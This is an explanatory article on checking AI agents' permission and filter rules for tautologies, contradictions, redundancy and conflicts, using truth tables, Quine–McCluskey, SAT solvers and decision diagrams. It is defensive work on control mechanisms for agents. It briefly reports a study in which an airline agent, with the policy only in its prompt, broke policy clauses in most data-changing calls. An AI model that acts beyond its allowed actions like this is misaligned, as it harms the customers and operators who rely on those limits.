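# Consistency checking of permission and filter rules for AI agents

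## Permission and filter rules for agents, and the faults they can contain

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to read files, run shell commands, look up a booking or issue a refund. Permission rules determine which of these actions go ahead, and filter rules determine which text may enter or leave the model. Consistency checking treats these rules as logical formulas and examines them, without running the agent, to find rules that always apply, never apply, make no difference or conflict with each other. The techniques come from logic and circuit design and are decades older than AI agents.

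A language model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. In a test published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a call to a refund tool carries an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product". The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the requested function and returns the result to the model. A rule pairs a condition on such a call with an effect, usually allow, ask or deny. The harness, or a server between the agent and its tools, evaluates the rules after the model has written the call and before anything runs, so it can block a call no matter how the model arrived at it.

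Instructions in the prompt offer no such guarantee. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an airline customer-service agent that had the airline's policy in its prompt but no rules to block its calls. Of the calls that changed data, 66.3% broke a clause of the policy, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while permission rules determine what the program allows.

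### Three forms of rule

Coding agents usually keep their rules in a settings file. The short file below combines patterns from Anthropic's *Configure permissions* and its later versions:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git * main)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)", "Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

Each entry names a tool and, in parentheses, a pattern for its argument. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. An allow rule lets the call run without a prompt, an ask rule pauses it until the user confirms, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code splits a chained command into parts and checks each part against the rules. The chain runs without a prompt only if every part is permitted, and if any part matches a deny rule, the whole chain is blocked.

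A second form sits on a server. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway intercepts every tool call outside the agent's own code and evaluates it against rules in Cedar, an open-source authorization language that its designers built with automated analysis in mind. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It states who may make the request (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and on what (the resource), and it can add conditions in `when` and `unless` clauses. AWS maps each tool to an action and puts the arguments of the call under `context.input`. With the long identifiers cut, a refund rule looks like this:

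```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The call with the amount of 750 fails the condition. If no other rule permits it, the gateway turns it down.

The third form is the text filter, which takes a prompt or an answer as input, whereas a permission rule takes a tool call. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the two as complementary, with filters governing what an agent says and permission rules governing what it does. The two forms can still share a language. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a Cedar rule that forbids a call when a classifier gives the prompt a violence score above 0.2. A model produces the score, but the rule only compares it with a fixed number.

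### Conditions as Boolean functions

In all three forms, a rule's condition reduces to atoms joined with *and*, *or* and *not*. An atom is a basic condition that is either true or false of a given request, such as "the amount is under $500", "the command begins with `git push`" or "the violence score is above 0.2". The rule's condition is therefore a Boolean function, which takes a combination of true-or-false values and returns true or false. A truth table lists the result for every combination.

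AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions of the shape "A or B and C", because the sentence has two readings. Suppose a shop allows refunds when "a manager has approved or the amount is under $500 and the customer has confirmed". With A for the manager's approval, B for the small amount and C for the customer's confirmation, the readings come out as follows:

| A: manager approved | B: under $500 | C: customer confirmed | (A or B) and C | A or (B and C) |
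|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | **no** | **yes** |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | **no** | **yes** |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The readings differ in two rows. In both, a manager has approved and the customer has not confirmed. Someone who tries the rule on a few ordinary refunds could easily miss them. The table covers every case, but its size doubles with each new atom, so ten atoms give 1,024 rows and thirty give more than a billion. Boolean minimisation and solvers give the same answers without the full table.

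### From matching rules to a decision

An agent usually has more than one rule. A rule set is all the rules a system evaluates together, plus a method for combining their effects. The same rules can yield different decisions under different methods.

Under deny-overrides, one matching deny rule overrides every allow rule. Cedar works this way, and so does Claude Code, which checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex applies the most restrictive of the matching decisions. The order in which the rules are written does not affect the result in any of the three.

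Under first-match, the system checks the rules in a fixed order and applies the first one that fits. Google's *Policy engine* describes such a scheme for Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, but its author's tier counts first, so any administrator's rule comes before any user's rule. Deny rules get no automatic precedence, so an administrator's allow rule with priority 0 overrides a user's deny rule with priority 999. OpenCode's *Permissions* describes the opposite scheme for another coding agent, in which the last matching rule applies and exceptions belong below the general rule.

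The default decision applies to any request that no rule matches. Cedar denies such requests. In other systems, the default can depend on a setting. According to Docker's *Permissions* documentation, its agent runner has four "safety modes" that range from asking about every unmatched call to running all of them.

| System | Documented by | Several rules match | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
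| Cedar | Cedar | forbid beats permit | deny |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | deny, then ask, then allow | the permission mode decides |
| Docker's agent runner | Docker | deny, then allow, then ask | the safety mode decides |
| Gemini CLI | Google | highest priority wins | built-in rules in the lowest tier usually allow reading and ask before writing |
| OpenCode | OpenCode | last match wins | ask, though a built-in rule at the top of the list allows everything |

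Small differences in this table can change whether an agent runs a command, asks first or blocks it. If an agent has an allow rule for all `git` commands and an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code prompts before each push, but Docker's runner pushes without prompting because it checks allow rules before ask rules. In another example, an agent has three rules in this order: ask about every shell command, allow `git * main`, deny `git push *`. The command `git push origin main` matches all three. Deny-overrides and OpenCode's last-match method both block it, while a first-match system that reads from the top stops at the first rule and asks. Swapping the last two rules makes OpenCode run the push without prompting but doesn't change what the other two methods decide.

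In the first-match case, the two lower rules are dead rules, which means they never decide an outcome, because the rule above them always applies first.

### Tautologies, contradictions, redundant rules and conflicts

A tautology is a condition that holds for every possible request. Suppose a database agent has a rule that allows any call that only reads data. The team adds "or the user has confirmed". During a migration, someone tired of the prompts adds "or the call changes data". Every call either only reads data or changes it, so the condition is now always true and confirmation no longer matters, although the rule still mentions it. A tautological allow rule permits every call that no deny rule blocks. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, shows a real example within a single tool. The instructor's settings file allows plain `Bash`, which approves every shell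 command, and then denies about twenty well-known destructive commands such as `rm -rf /`. The slides advise students not to start with this setup, because the deny list "cannot block what it does not match".

Some tautologies are deliberate, and a checker can establish that a condition is always true without showing whether its author intended that. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown, a forbid rule with no conditions, which stops every tool call at the gateway. OpenCode's built-in rule that allows everything is harmless because any later rule that matches overrides it.

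A contradiction is a condition that holds for no possible request. Suppose a travel company wants to "block bookings in the EU and the UK", and the rule is written as "deny when the region is EU and the region is UK". A booking has only one region, so the rule never fires. A contradictory deny rule like this protects nothing, and it is easy to miss because it produces no errors or user complaints. A contradictory allow rule does less harm, because the agent stops or asks when it should have gone ahead, and somebody eventually notices. A plain truth table doesn't reveal the contradiction in this example, because it includes a row in which both atoms are true. Excluding that row requires knowing that a booking has only one region.

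Rules can also fail to apply for reasons outside their logic. Claude Code accepts the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)`, which looks like a ban on searching the `docs` folder. But the program checks searches only against `Read` rules, so the `Grep` rule never applies, just as if its condition contradicted itself.

A redundant rule is one whose removal changes no decision. The sample configuration in Docker's documentation allows `read_file` and, on the next line, `read_*`, which already covers it. This redundancy is harmless until someone edits the rules. An editor who wants the agent to ask before it opens a file might delete the `read_file` line and reasonably believe that is enough, but the agent would still read files without asking because `read_*` allows it. In a file of two hundred rules, the wider pattern may be far from the deleted line and easy to miss.

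This finding also needs interpretation. In a system that denies by default, a forbid rule is redundant if no rule currently permits the action. AWS still recommends such rules for restrictions that must always hold, because a colleague may later write a permit rule that is too broad. Deleting the forbid rule would remove that protection.

A conflict exists when two rules with opposing effects can both apply to the same request. In the settings file shown earlier, `git push origin main` matches both the allow pattern `git * main` and the deny pattern `git push *`. Anthropic's own example configuration included this pair, and Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules with an asterisk in that position. Many conflicts are just the normal way to write an exception. In an AWS example, a permit rule lets all users view a model's results and a forbid rule withholds the highly sensitive ones.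 A conflict causes harm when the person writing the rules assumes the wrong combining method. Someone who denies `aws *` in Claude Code and then allows the narrower `aws s3 ls` probably expects the specific rule to take precedence, but the broad deny rule always overrides it.

### Where rules come from

A handwritten rule is meant to cover an action but often matches only a piece of text. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports on a research group that used deny rules to keep a coding agent away from part of the group's code. Over seven weeks of ordinary work, the rules produced 64 denials. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one command matched a rule, so the harmless commands failed too. None of the denials blocked ordinary work on the protected files. The figures come from one group, whose protected files rarely changed, and they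 don't cover reads that the rules failed to block.

Hand-written rules also come from several sources. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists the user, the project, the organisation and other tools as sources whose rules can disagree. Each source's list may be sensible on its own, and the conflicts and duplicates appear only when the harness merges the lists.

Other rules accumulate from one-off approvals. When a user answers a prompt in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program can save an allow rule that applies to future sessions in the same repository. Approving a chained command can add up to five rules. The saved rule may also be broader than the command that prompted it. In OpenCode, choosing "Allow always" for `git status --short` may save `git status *`, and some tools propose a bare asterisk. OpenAI advises Codex users to review the suggested pattern before they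 accept it. A user in the middle of a task has little reason to compare the new rule with those already in the file, so one-off approvals tend to produce redundant rules and allow rules that are too broad. They can also produce exact duplicates; a February 2026 change to OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy* stopped the program from appending rules already in the file. Old approvals can also remain in force after the user's intentions change. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* counts an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny rule as a failure of the harness. Claude Code and OpenCode guard against this by giving configured deny rules precedence over saved approvals.

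A third way to write rules is to have a language model translate them from a written policy. AWS's guide advises against vague conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable", because the generator would have to invent a number. AWS's service also checks whether the generated rules are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from a policy that told the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight read-only tools, including the one that checks a flight's status. Neither rule is a tautology or a contradiction. The first is inoperable, meaning that it is logically consistent but cannot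 work with the tools the agent has, and finding the fault requires comparing the rule with those tools.

A program can also propose rules from logs of tool calls, choosing rules that fit what the agent did and what people approved. But the log may not show how general a rule should be. If every approved refund came from one agent and was under $200, the log fits a rule about the agent, a rule about the amount and a rule that requires both. These rules differ only on calls that are not in the log. If the program keeps all three, the allow rules overlap, and the third is redundant because each of the others already allows every call it allows. Deny rules are harder to obtain this way, since the calls they should stop may never have occurred during the logged period.

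## Finding always-true, never-true and redundant rules by Boolean minimisation

Boolean minimisation rewrites a condition as the shortest equivalent list of alternatives. Each alternative, called a term, joins atoms or negated atoms with *and*, and *or* joins the terms. Engineers developed the technique to build circuits from fewer parts. It suits permission rules because a set of allow rules is already a list of alternatives, and a call goes through if any one of them holds.

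The best-known procedure is the Quine–McCluskey method, which Willard Van Orman Quine published in 1952 and Edward McCluskey extended in 1956. In the examples below, every rule is an allow rule and the default decision is to deny. Deny rules need a further step because they block calls that the allow rules would permit.

### Merging rows that differ in one atom

Take a coding agent whose rules use three atoms. R means that the tool is read-only, P that the path lies inside the project folder, and C that the user has confirmed. With ∧ for *and*, ∨ for *or* and ¬ for *not*, the agent has these allow rules:

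- R ∧ P: read-only tools may work inside the project.
- ¬R ∧ C: tools that can change something may run once the user has confirmed.
- P ∧ C: any tool may work inside the project once the user has confirmed.

The method starts from the truth table, here with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| R | P | C | R ∧ P | ¬R ∧ C | P ∧ C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | | | deny |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | ✓ | | allow |
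| 0 | 1 | 0 | | | | deny |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | ✓ | ✓ | allow |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | | | deny |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | | | | deny |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ✓ | | | allow |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ✓ | | ✓ | allow |

The rows that end in "allow" are 001, 011, 110 and 111, with the digits in the order R, P, C. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) defines the meaning of a rule set as the list of its "allow" rows. Two rule sets are then equivalent if their lists match, even if their rules are written differently.

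Next, the method merges true rows that differ in a single atom. Rows 110 and 111 differ only in C, and the agent may proceed in both, so confirmation makes no difference there. The two rows become 11–, which is the term R ∧ P. The dash stands for "either value". Similarly, 001 and 011 merge into 0–1, which is ¬R ∧ C, and 011 and 111 merge into –11, which is P ∧ C. Rows 001 and 111 cannot merge because they differ in two atoms. A program usually groups the rows by their number of ones first, since rows that differ in one atom are always in neighbouring groups.

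The merging then repeats with the new terms. Two terms can merge if their dashes are in the same places and they differ in exactly one digit. Here the three dashes are all in different places, so the merging stops.

The remaining terms are the prime implicants. A term is an implicant if the agent may proceed whenever the term holds. An implicant is prime if dropping any of its atoms would leave a term that is no longer an implicant. P ∧ C is prime because C alone would also cover row 101, a confirmed read outside the project, which no rule allows.

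### Choosing a smallest cover

The last step picks as few prime implicants as possible that still account for every true row. A chart shows which term covers which row:

| Prime implicant | 001 | 011 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R ∧ P | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| ¬R ∧ C | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| P ∧ C | | ✓ | | ✓ |

Only ¬R ∧ C covers row 001, and only R ∧ P covers row 110, so any cover must include both. Together they cover all four rows, so the rule P ∧ C is redundant and the result is (R ∧ P) ∨ (¬R ∧ C). A confirmed call inside the project uses either a read-only tool, which R ∧ P allows, or some other tool, which ¬R ∧ C allows. This is an instance of the consensus theorem.

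Neither of the other rules alone makes P ∧ C redundant, because R ∧ P does not cover row 011 and ¬R ∧ C does not cover row 111. A checker that compares rules two at a time therefore finds no redundancy.

Such pairwise checks are common. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013) describes a program that derives rules from existing permissions and drops a rule as redundant if a single other rule covers it. Work on expert systems, an older kind of AI program built from if-then rules, also describes pairwise checks. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* gives an example in which two rules have the same conclusion, but one requires two conditions and the other requires only one of them.

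A program can also miss joint redundancy if it skips the last step of Quine–McCluskey, which is to choose a smallest cover. *Simple Laws about Nonprominent Properties of Binary Relations* (2018) used prime implicants to search for mathematical laws, but skipped this step and reported the laws in order of appearance. Its output could include the law that no relation is both reflexive and asymmetric, although that follows from two other laws on the list: asymmetric relations are irreflexive, and no relation is both reflexive and irreflexive.

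A pairwise check is enough in the common case where no rule contains a negated atom and the atoms are independent of each other. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that a rule without negated conditions continues to hold when further conditions become true. If several such rules jointly cover a rule *r*, at least one of them must hold in the row where only the atoms of *r* are true. That rule can use only atoms that *r* also uses, so it covers *r* on its own. The argument doesn't apply to the R/P/C example because one rule there contains R and another contains ¬R. Renaming ¬R as a separate atom, "the tool can write", wouldn't help, since R and the new atom would still depend on each other.

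### Three rules that allow everything

Rules can also combine to remove every restriction. Suppose rules C and R let an agent do anything the user has confirmed and use any read-only tool. Someone then sets up an overnight job that has to change files while nobody is there to confirm, and adds the rule ¬R ∧ ¬C. The author meant this rule only for the overnight job but left out a condition that identifies the job, so the three rules together permit every action.

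The new rule, which a reviewer might well question, is the narrowest of the three. It applies to one of the four combinations of R and C, while each of the others applies to two. Any two of the rules leave at least one combination denied, but all three together allow all four. Rows 00 and 01 (in the order R, C) merge into 0–, rows 10 and 11 merge into 1–, and these two merge into – –. This term has no atoms left and is always true, so the default decision never applies.

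A search for redundant rules would find none here, because removing any of the three rules would cause some requests to be denied again. Without ¬R ∧ ¬C, the agent can no longer make unconfirmed changes, which is presumably what the team wants. Without C, the agent would be denied only when it tried to change a file with the user's confirmation. Both repairs are equally good logically, so someone who knows what the rules are for has to choose between them.

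### Reading the output

A minimiser's output can be a constant or a list of terms. The constant 1 means that the condition holds in every row of the truth table. A single rule that reduces to 1 is a tautology. If the whole set reduces to 1, the rules together allow everything, even if no single rule does. The constant 0 means that the condition holds in no row. A single rule that reduces to 0 is a contradiction, and if the whole set reduces to 0, the agent may not do anything.

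Balasubramaniam and Fong (2013), in *A White-Box Policy Analysis and its Efficient Implementation*, suggest replacing any part of a policy that always gives the same decision with that decision, much as a compiler replaces a constant expression with its value. They add that such a part may come from a later revision or a design flaw. Simplifying the rule would hide the evidence of which it was, so it is worth finding out first.

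An atom that appears nowhere in the output doesn't affect the decision. If C no longer appears, for example, the user's confirmation doesn't matter, even if the rules seem to depend on it.

A missing term is harder to interpret. It may mean that a rule is redundant, as with P ∧ C, but there are other explanations:

| Written allow rules | Minimised form | Is a written rule redundant? |
|---|---|---|
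| R ∧ P, ¬R ∧ C, P ∧ C | (R ∧ P) ∨ (¬R ∧ C) | yes, P ∧ C |
| R, ¬R ∧ C | R ∨ C | no, but ¬R is unnecessary in the second rule |
| R ∧ P, ¬R ∧ P | P | no, the method has merged them |

In the last line, deleting the rule because R ∧ P is missing from the output would stop the agent from reading files in the project.

The middle line shows an unnecessary atom inside a necessary rule. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such atoms in classification rules produced by machine learning. Of 196 decision trees built with the scikit-learn library, 175 contained at least one atom that was unnecessary because other rules already covered the cases it excluded. Such an atom doesn't change any decisions, but it misleads readers about what the rule depends on.

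The output can even consist entirely of terms that nobody wrote. For example, the rules R ∧ ¬P, P ∧ ¬C and C ∧ ¬R together allow every row except 000 and 111. Each covers two rows that the others don't, so none can be removed. But ¬R ∧ P, ¬P ∧ C and ¬C ∧ R cover the same six rows. Both lists are as short as possible, so a minimiser may return either.

Guarnieri, Arrigoni Neri and colleagues (2013), in *On the Notion of Redundancy in Access Control Policies*, therefore distinguish removing written rules until none of those left is redundant from finding the smallest equivalent set, which may contain new rules. They had no large collection of real policies to test on, so they built test policies from a database of scientific papers, with rules such as "an author may read and write the paper but not review it". Removing rules alone reduced their largest example from 451 rules to 149. In a separate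 test that allowed new rules, a set of 62 shrank to 13.

The new rules that minimisation produces may suit a machine that has to decide quickly, but they are less useful to a team that maintains an agent's settings. A new rule has no author, comment or recorded reason, and it may combine a user's rule with one from the organisation. To report on the rules people wrote, the checker has to test those rules directly.

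### Testing the written rules one at a time

Among allow rules, a rule *r* is redundant if there is no call that *r* allows and all the others miss. The test is therefore whether this formula can ever be true:

r ∧ ¬(r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ … ∨ rₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are all the other allow rules. If no combination of atom values makes the formula true, *r* is redundant. Siala and colleagues give the same test and note that each rule needs only one call to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

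For P ∧ C, the formula requires P and C to be true while R ∧ P and ¬R ∧ C are both false. With P true, R ∧ P is false only if R is false. With C true, ¬R ∧ C is false only if R is true. R can't be both true and false, so P ∧ C is redundant. For R ∧ P, the solver finds a case where R and P are true and C is false, which is an unconfirmed read inside the project. This is an example of what would stop working if the team deleted R ∧ P.

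The test applies to one deletion at a time. If a rule appears twice, each copy is redundant because of the other. A program that deletes every redundant rule at once would remove both copies and change the agent's permissions. The program must delete one copy and then test the remaining rules again.

Guarnieri and colleagues point out a less obvious version of the problem, in which one rule has the same effect as two others combined, as with P, R ∧ P and ¬R ∧ P. Each of these rules is redundant at the start. If the program removes P first, it has to keep the other two. If it removes R ∧ P first, it can then remove ¬R ∧ P as well, leaving only P. Both results are correct and free of redundancy, but one has twice as many rules. Siala and colleagues also warn that the order of removal can change the result.

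A useful report would show each redundant rule with the rules that make it redundant, and let a person choose which to remove. If one of two duplicates comes from the organisation's settings and the other from a user's, the team will usually want to keep the organisation's copy.

A checker should report never-true and always-true rules before redundant ones. A rule that never applies also counts as redundant, because removing it changes nothing, but "redundant" is a poor description of a rule that doesn't do what its author intended. An allow rule that always applies makes every other allow rule redundant, so it alone may account for a list of forty redundant rules.

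Siala and colleagues removed duplicates and rules that never apply before they looked for redundancy. They found at least one redundant rule in 42 of 180 rule sets from a program called Boomer and in 16 of 127 from one called Orange. The Boomer sets averaged about 100 rules and the Orange sets about 175. The search often took a few seconds and occasionally about a minute. These are classification rules written by learning programs, so the rates are weak evidence of how often permission files contain redundant rules, but the timings suggest that the test is practical for a few hundred rules.

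One more call to the solver detects that the three rules together allow everything. It checks whether all the rules can be false at once. If they can't, the default decision never applies. Siala and colleagues use this test to check whether a rule set's default rule ever applies.

### Combinations that cannot occur

A truth table treats the atoms as independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a developer wants to let an agent read any file except a private key file and `.env`, which holds passwords. The developer writes "allow reading if the path is not the .env file or not the key file". This rule is ¬E ∨ ¬K, where E means "the path is the .env file" and K means "the path is the key file".

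| E | K | ¬E ∨ ¬K | Can one path do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The rule is false only in the last row of the plain table, so it is not a tautology there. The minimiser returns it unchanged, and a checker reports no fault. But the last row can't occur, because one path can't be both files. The rule is true in the other three rows, so it lets the agent read everything, including the two files it was supposed to protect. The developer needed to join the conditions with *and*, as in ¬E ∧ ¬K.

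The last row is a don't-care, a combination that cannot occur, so the minimiser may treat it as true or false, whichever gives the shorter result. The Quine–McCluskey method includes don't-cares when merging rows, because they can help form shorter terms, but leaves them out of the cover chart, because the final terms don't have to cover them. Here the last row merges with the other three, and the result is the constant 1. The ban on bookings in "the EU and the UK" reduces to the constant 0, because its only true row is the impossible one and the minimiser treats that row as false.

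A solver needs the same knowledge as an extra formula, in this case ¬(E ∧ K). Balasubramaniam and Fong give the example of a university where every departmental resource is also a university resource. Their checker adds "not departmental, or university" to each question, which rules out departmental resources that are not university resources. Siala and colleagues use a program to generate many of these formulas from the values in the rules. For the Orange rule sets, this background knowledge had an average size of about 12,000, compared with about 400 for the rules themselves.

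If the checker isn't given the fact that one path can't be two files, it misses the faulty rule, but everything it reports is still correct. A false fact rules out combinations that do occur, so the checker may report a rule as redundant when deleting it would change a decision. In the `.env` example, E and K can't both be true of a single path, but they can both be true of a shell command, because one command can print two files. The rule then blocks that command but allows the agent to read the same files one after the other.

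Replacing written rules with minimised ones also calls for caution, because the facts about which combinations are impossible may be false. To save a term, the minimiser may have treated an "impossible" combination as allowed. If a new tool later makes that combination possible, the agent has a permission that nobody decided to give it.

### What the checks cost

Several steps of the Quine–McCluskey method can require a lot of computation. The truth table, for example, has 2ⁿ rows, where *n* is the number of different atoms across all the rules. Two hundred rules that share the same eight atoms need only 256 rows, whereas twenty rules that each add two new atoms need more than a trillion.

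Some systems have far too many conditions for a full truth table. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) examines a guide with 507 security settings for Windows 10, some of which may stop other software from working. Its method tests selected combinations of settings, records the results as a truth table and minimises that table to find the largest group of settings that breaks nothing. The tests cover every combination within any small group of settings, but they can miss a failure that depends on a larger group.

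The number of prime implicants can grow faster than the number of rows. Each atom can appear in a term as it is, appear negated or be absent, so n atoms give 3ⁿ possible terms. For example, a condition that holds when at least three and at most six of nine atoms are true has 420 true rows. Each of its prime implicants fixes three atoms as true and three as false, and there are 1,680 ways to choose them. The merging step can therefore produce a list several times longer than the one it started with, although permission rules rarely look like this.

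Choosing the smallest cover is also hard. According to Wolfram Science, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of prime implicants, and finding a minimal form is in general NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A checker must decide whether a formula is always true (a tautology), but it can skip finding the smallest cover because the rule set doesn't have to be as short as possible. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation can never be true, so tautology checking is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Balasubramaniam and Fong prove that a related problem for combined policies, deciding whether a given part of a policy can ever return a given decision, is NP-complete.

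Guarnieri and colleagues show that a program can quickly check whether a policy contains any redundant rule, but in their model each rule lists its users, actions and resources explicitly, so the program can go through the cases one by one. A rule made of atoms describes the same cases in a much shorter form, and the exponential work comes from expanding it. Even in their model, confirming that a policy is the smallest possible is still hard.

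These are worst cases. A rule set with ten atoms is trivial for a computer, and many larger ones are easy in practice because most rules share few atoms.

### Espresso, decision diagrams and SAT solvers

Small rule sets can use the method as it stands. According to its developer's page on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, *boolean-algebra-engine* checks AI agents' rules with truth tables and Quine–McCluskey. It accepts up to 26 atoms, one for each capital letter, but its developer says that another package, SymPy, works better beyond about 15. The tool reports contradictions, tautologies and pairs of rules that are equivalent or can't both hold. Comparing rules in pairs would miss both joint effects in the R/P/C examples.

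An earlier version of the page on PyPI also counted redundant rules. In its example of six loan rules, the summary lists one as redundant, although two of the conditions are special cases of others. "A and B and C" is a special case of "A and B", and "not B and not C" is a special case of "not B". This mismatch is a reason to check what such a count means.

The developer built the tool because language models make mistakes with such questions. In the developer's own benchmark, models with up to 70 billion parameters wrongly answered 17% to 50% of questions about whether two conditions could both hold. Those models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a current model would do. In any case, an exact answer to a question of this size takes a few milliseconds to compute.

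*A novel framework for systematic propositional formula simplification based on existential graphs* (Francès de Mas and Bowles, 2024) describes Quine–McCluskey as unusable for larger problems and names Espresso as one of the alternatives. Espresso, a program from circuit design, works directly on the terms without building the full table. It repeatedly enlarges terms, drops those that the rest already cover and shrinks others to allow further improvement. The result is equivalent to the input but may not be the shortest possible, so Espresso is better suited to tidying a large rule set than to reporting on individual written rules.

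A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests the atoms in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". A program builds it by merging identical parts and leaving out tests that don't affect the result. For a given order, each condition has exactly one such diagram. A tautology therefore shrinks to the single answer "true", and two rule sets are equivalent if their diagrams are identical. A team can use this to compare its rules before and after an edit. Balasubramaniam and Fong cite earlier tools that combine two diagrams to show which requests get a different decision.

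The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the conditions. Suppose an agent has ten tools and each needs its own kind of confirmation. The diagram has 22 nodes if it tests each tool together with its confirmation, but 2,048 if it tests all the tools first and all the confirmations afterwards.

A SAT solver is usually the best choice for the rule-by-rule test. It looks for a single combination that makes a formula true, ruling out large groups of combinations at once as it searches. It can still be slow on some formulas, but modern solvers routinely handle thousands of atoms. For *k* rules, a full check takes about 3*k* + 1 solver calls. Three calls test each rule: whether it can be true, whether it can be false, and whether it allows anything that the other rules don't. One more call tests whether all the rules can be false together. The program has to repeat some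 of these calls after each deletion.

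## Conflicts and dead rules when allow and deny rules are combined

Once a rule set contains deny rules, an allow rule can be useless even though no other allow rule covers it, because deny rules may block every call it matches. A checker therefore needs one formula for the whole rule set. Under deny-overrides, with deny as the default decision, a call goes through exactly when this formula is true:

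(a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₘ) ∧ ¬(d₁ ∨ … ∨ dₙ)

Here a₁ to aₘ are the allow rules and d₁ to dₙ are the deny rules. If we write *Allow* for the first bracket and *Deny* for the second, the formula becomes Allow ∧ ¬Deny.

### Tests under deny-overrides

A rule is redundant if deleting it changes no decision, so redundancy can be tested by comparing the formula before and after the deletion. For an allow rule *a*, let Allow′ stand for the other allow rules. The formula is (Allow′ ∨ a) ∧ ¬Deny before the deletion and Allow′ ∧ ¬Deny afterwards. The results differ only for calls that *a* matches and no other allow or deny rule matches. If a solver finds no such call, *a* is redundant.

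The same comparison works for a deny rule *d*, where Deny′ stands for the other deny rules. Deleting *d* changes the decision only for calls that *d* matches, some allow rule permits, and no other deny rule blocks.

| Finding | Formula that has no solution |
|---|---|
| Deny rules override all of *a* | a ∧ ¬Deny |
| Allow rule *a* is redundant | a ∧ ¬Allow′ ∧ ¬Deny |
| Deny rule *d* is redundant | d ∧ Allow ∧ ¬Deny′ |
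| *a* and *d* do not conflict | a ∧ d |

The coding agent from the previous section can serve as an example, with R for a read-only tool, P for a path inside the project and C for the user's confirmation. It now has five rules:

- Allow R ∧ P: read-only tools may work inside the project.
- Allow ¬R ∧ C: tools that can change something may run once the user has confirmed.
- Allow R ∧ ¬P ∧ C: read-only tools may work outside the project once the user has confirmed.
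- Deny ¬P: nothing may work outside the project.
- Deny ¬R ∧ ¬C: nothing may make unconfirmed changes.

The deny rule ¬P always overrides the third allow rule, which applies only when ¬P holds. The agent therefore can't read a file outside the project, even if the user confirms. The deny rule ¬R ∧ ¬C is redundant because every allow rule requires either a read-only tool or the user's confirmation, so the default decision already blocks unconfirmed changes. The deny rule ¬P is not redundant, because it blocks confirmed changes outside the project.

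Suppose the team replaces the third allow rule with a broader rule C, which allows anything the user has confirmed. The deny rules no longer override the whole rule, because C also matches calls inside the project. The other allow rules don't fully cover C either, because they leave out confirmed reads outside the project. But the deny rule ¬P blocks exactly those reads, and the other allow rules cover everything else that C permits. C is therefore redundant, but a checker that looked only at the allow rules would miss this.

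Conflicts are simpler to find. An allow rule and a deny rule conflict when both match the same call, so comparing each allow rule with each deny rule finds every conflict. For 100 allow rules and 50 deny rules, that takes 5,000 small solver queries. Comparing pairs is not enough for the other tests. For example, if one deny rule blocks a deployment tool on weekdays and another blocks it at weekends, together they completely override an allow rule for the tool, though neither does so alone.

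### First-match and the firewall precedent

Under first-match, a rule decides only the calls that get past the rules above it. For the rule in position *i*, those are the calls that satisfy

rᵢ ∧ ¬(r₁ ∨ … ∨ rᵢ₋₁)

If this formula has no solution, the rule is dead, regardless of its effect or those of the earlier rules. For a last-match system such as OpenCode, the checker uses the later rules instead of the earlier ones. For Gemini CLI, it first sorts the rules by tier and priority.

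A rule that isn't dead can still be redundant. For example, a final rule that denies everything decides every call that reaches it, but if the default is also deny, those calls would be denied without it. To detect redundant rules, the checker also has to compute what the later rules and the default would decide if the rule were removed.

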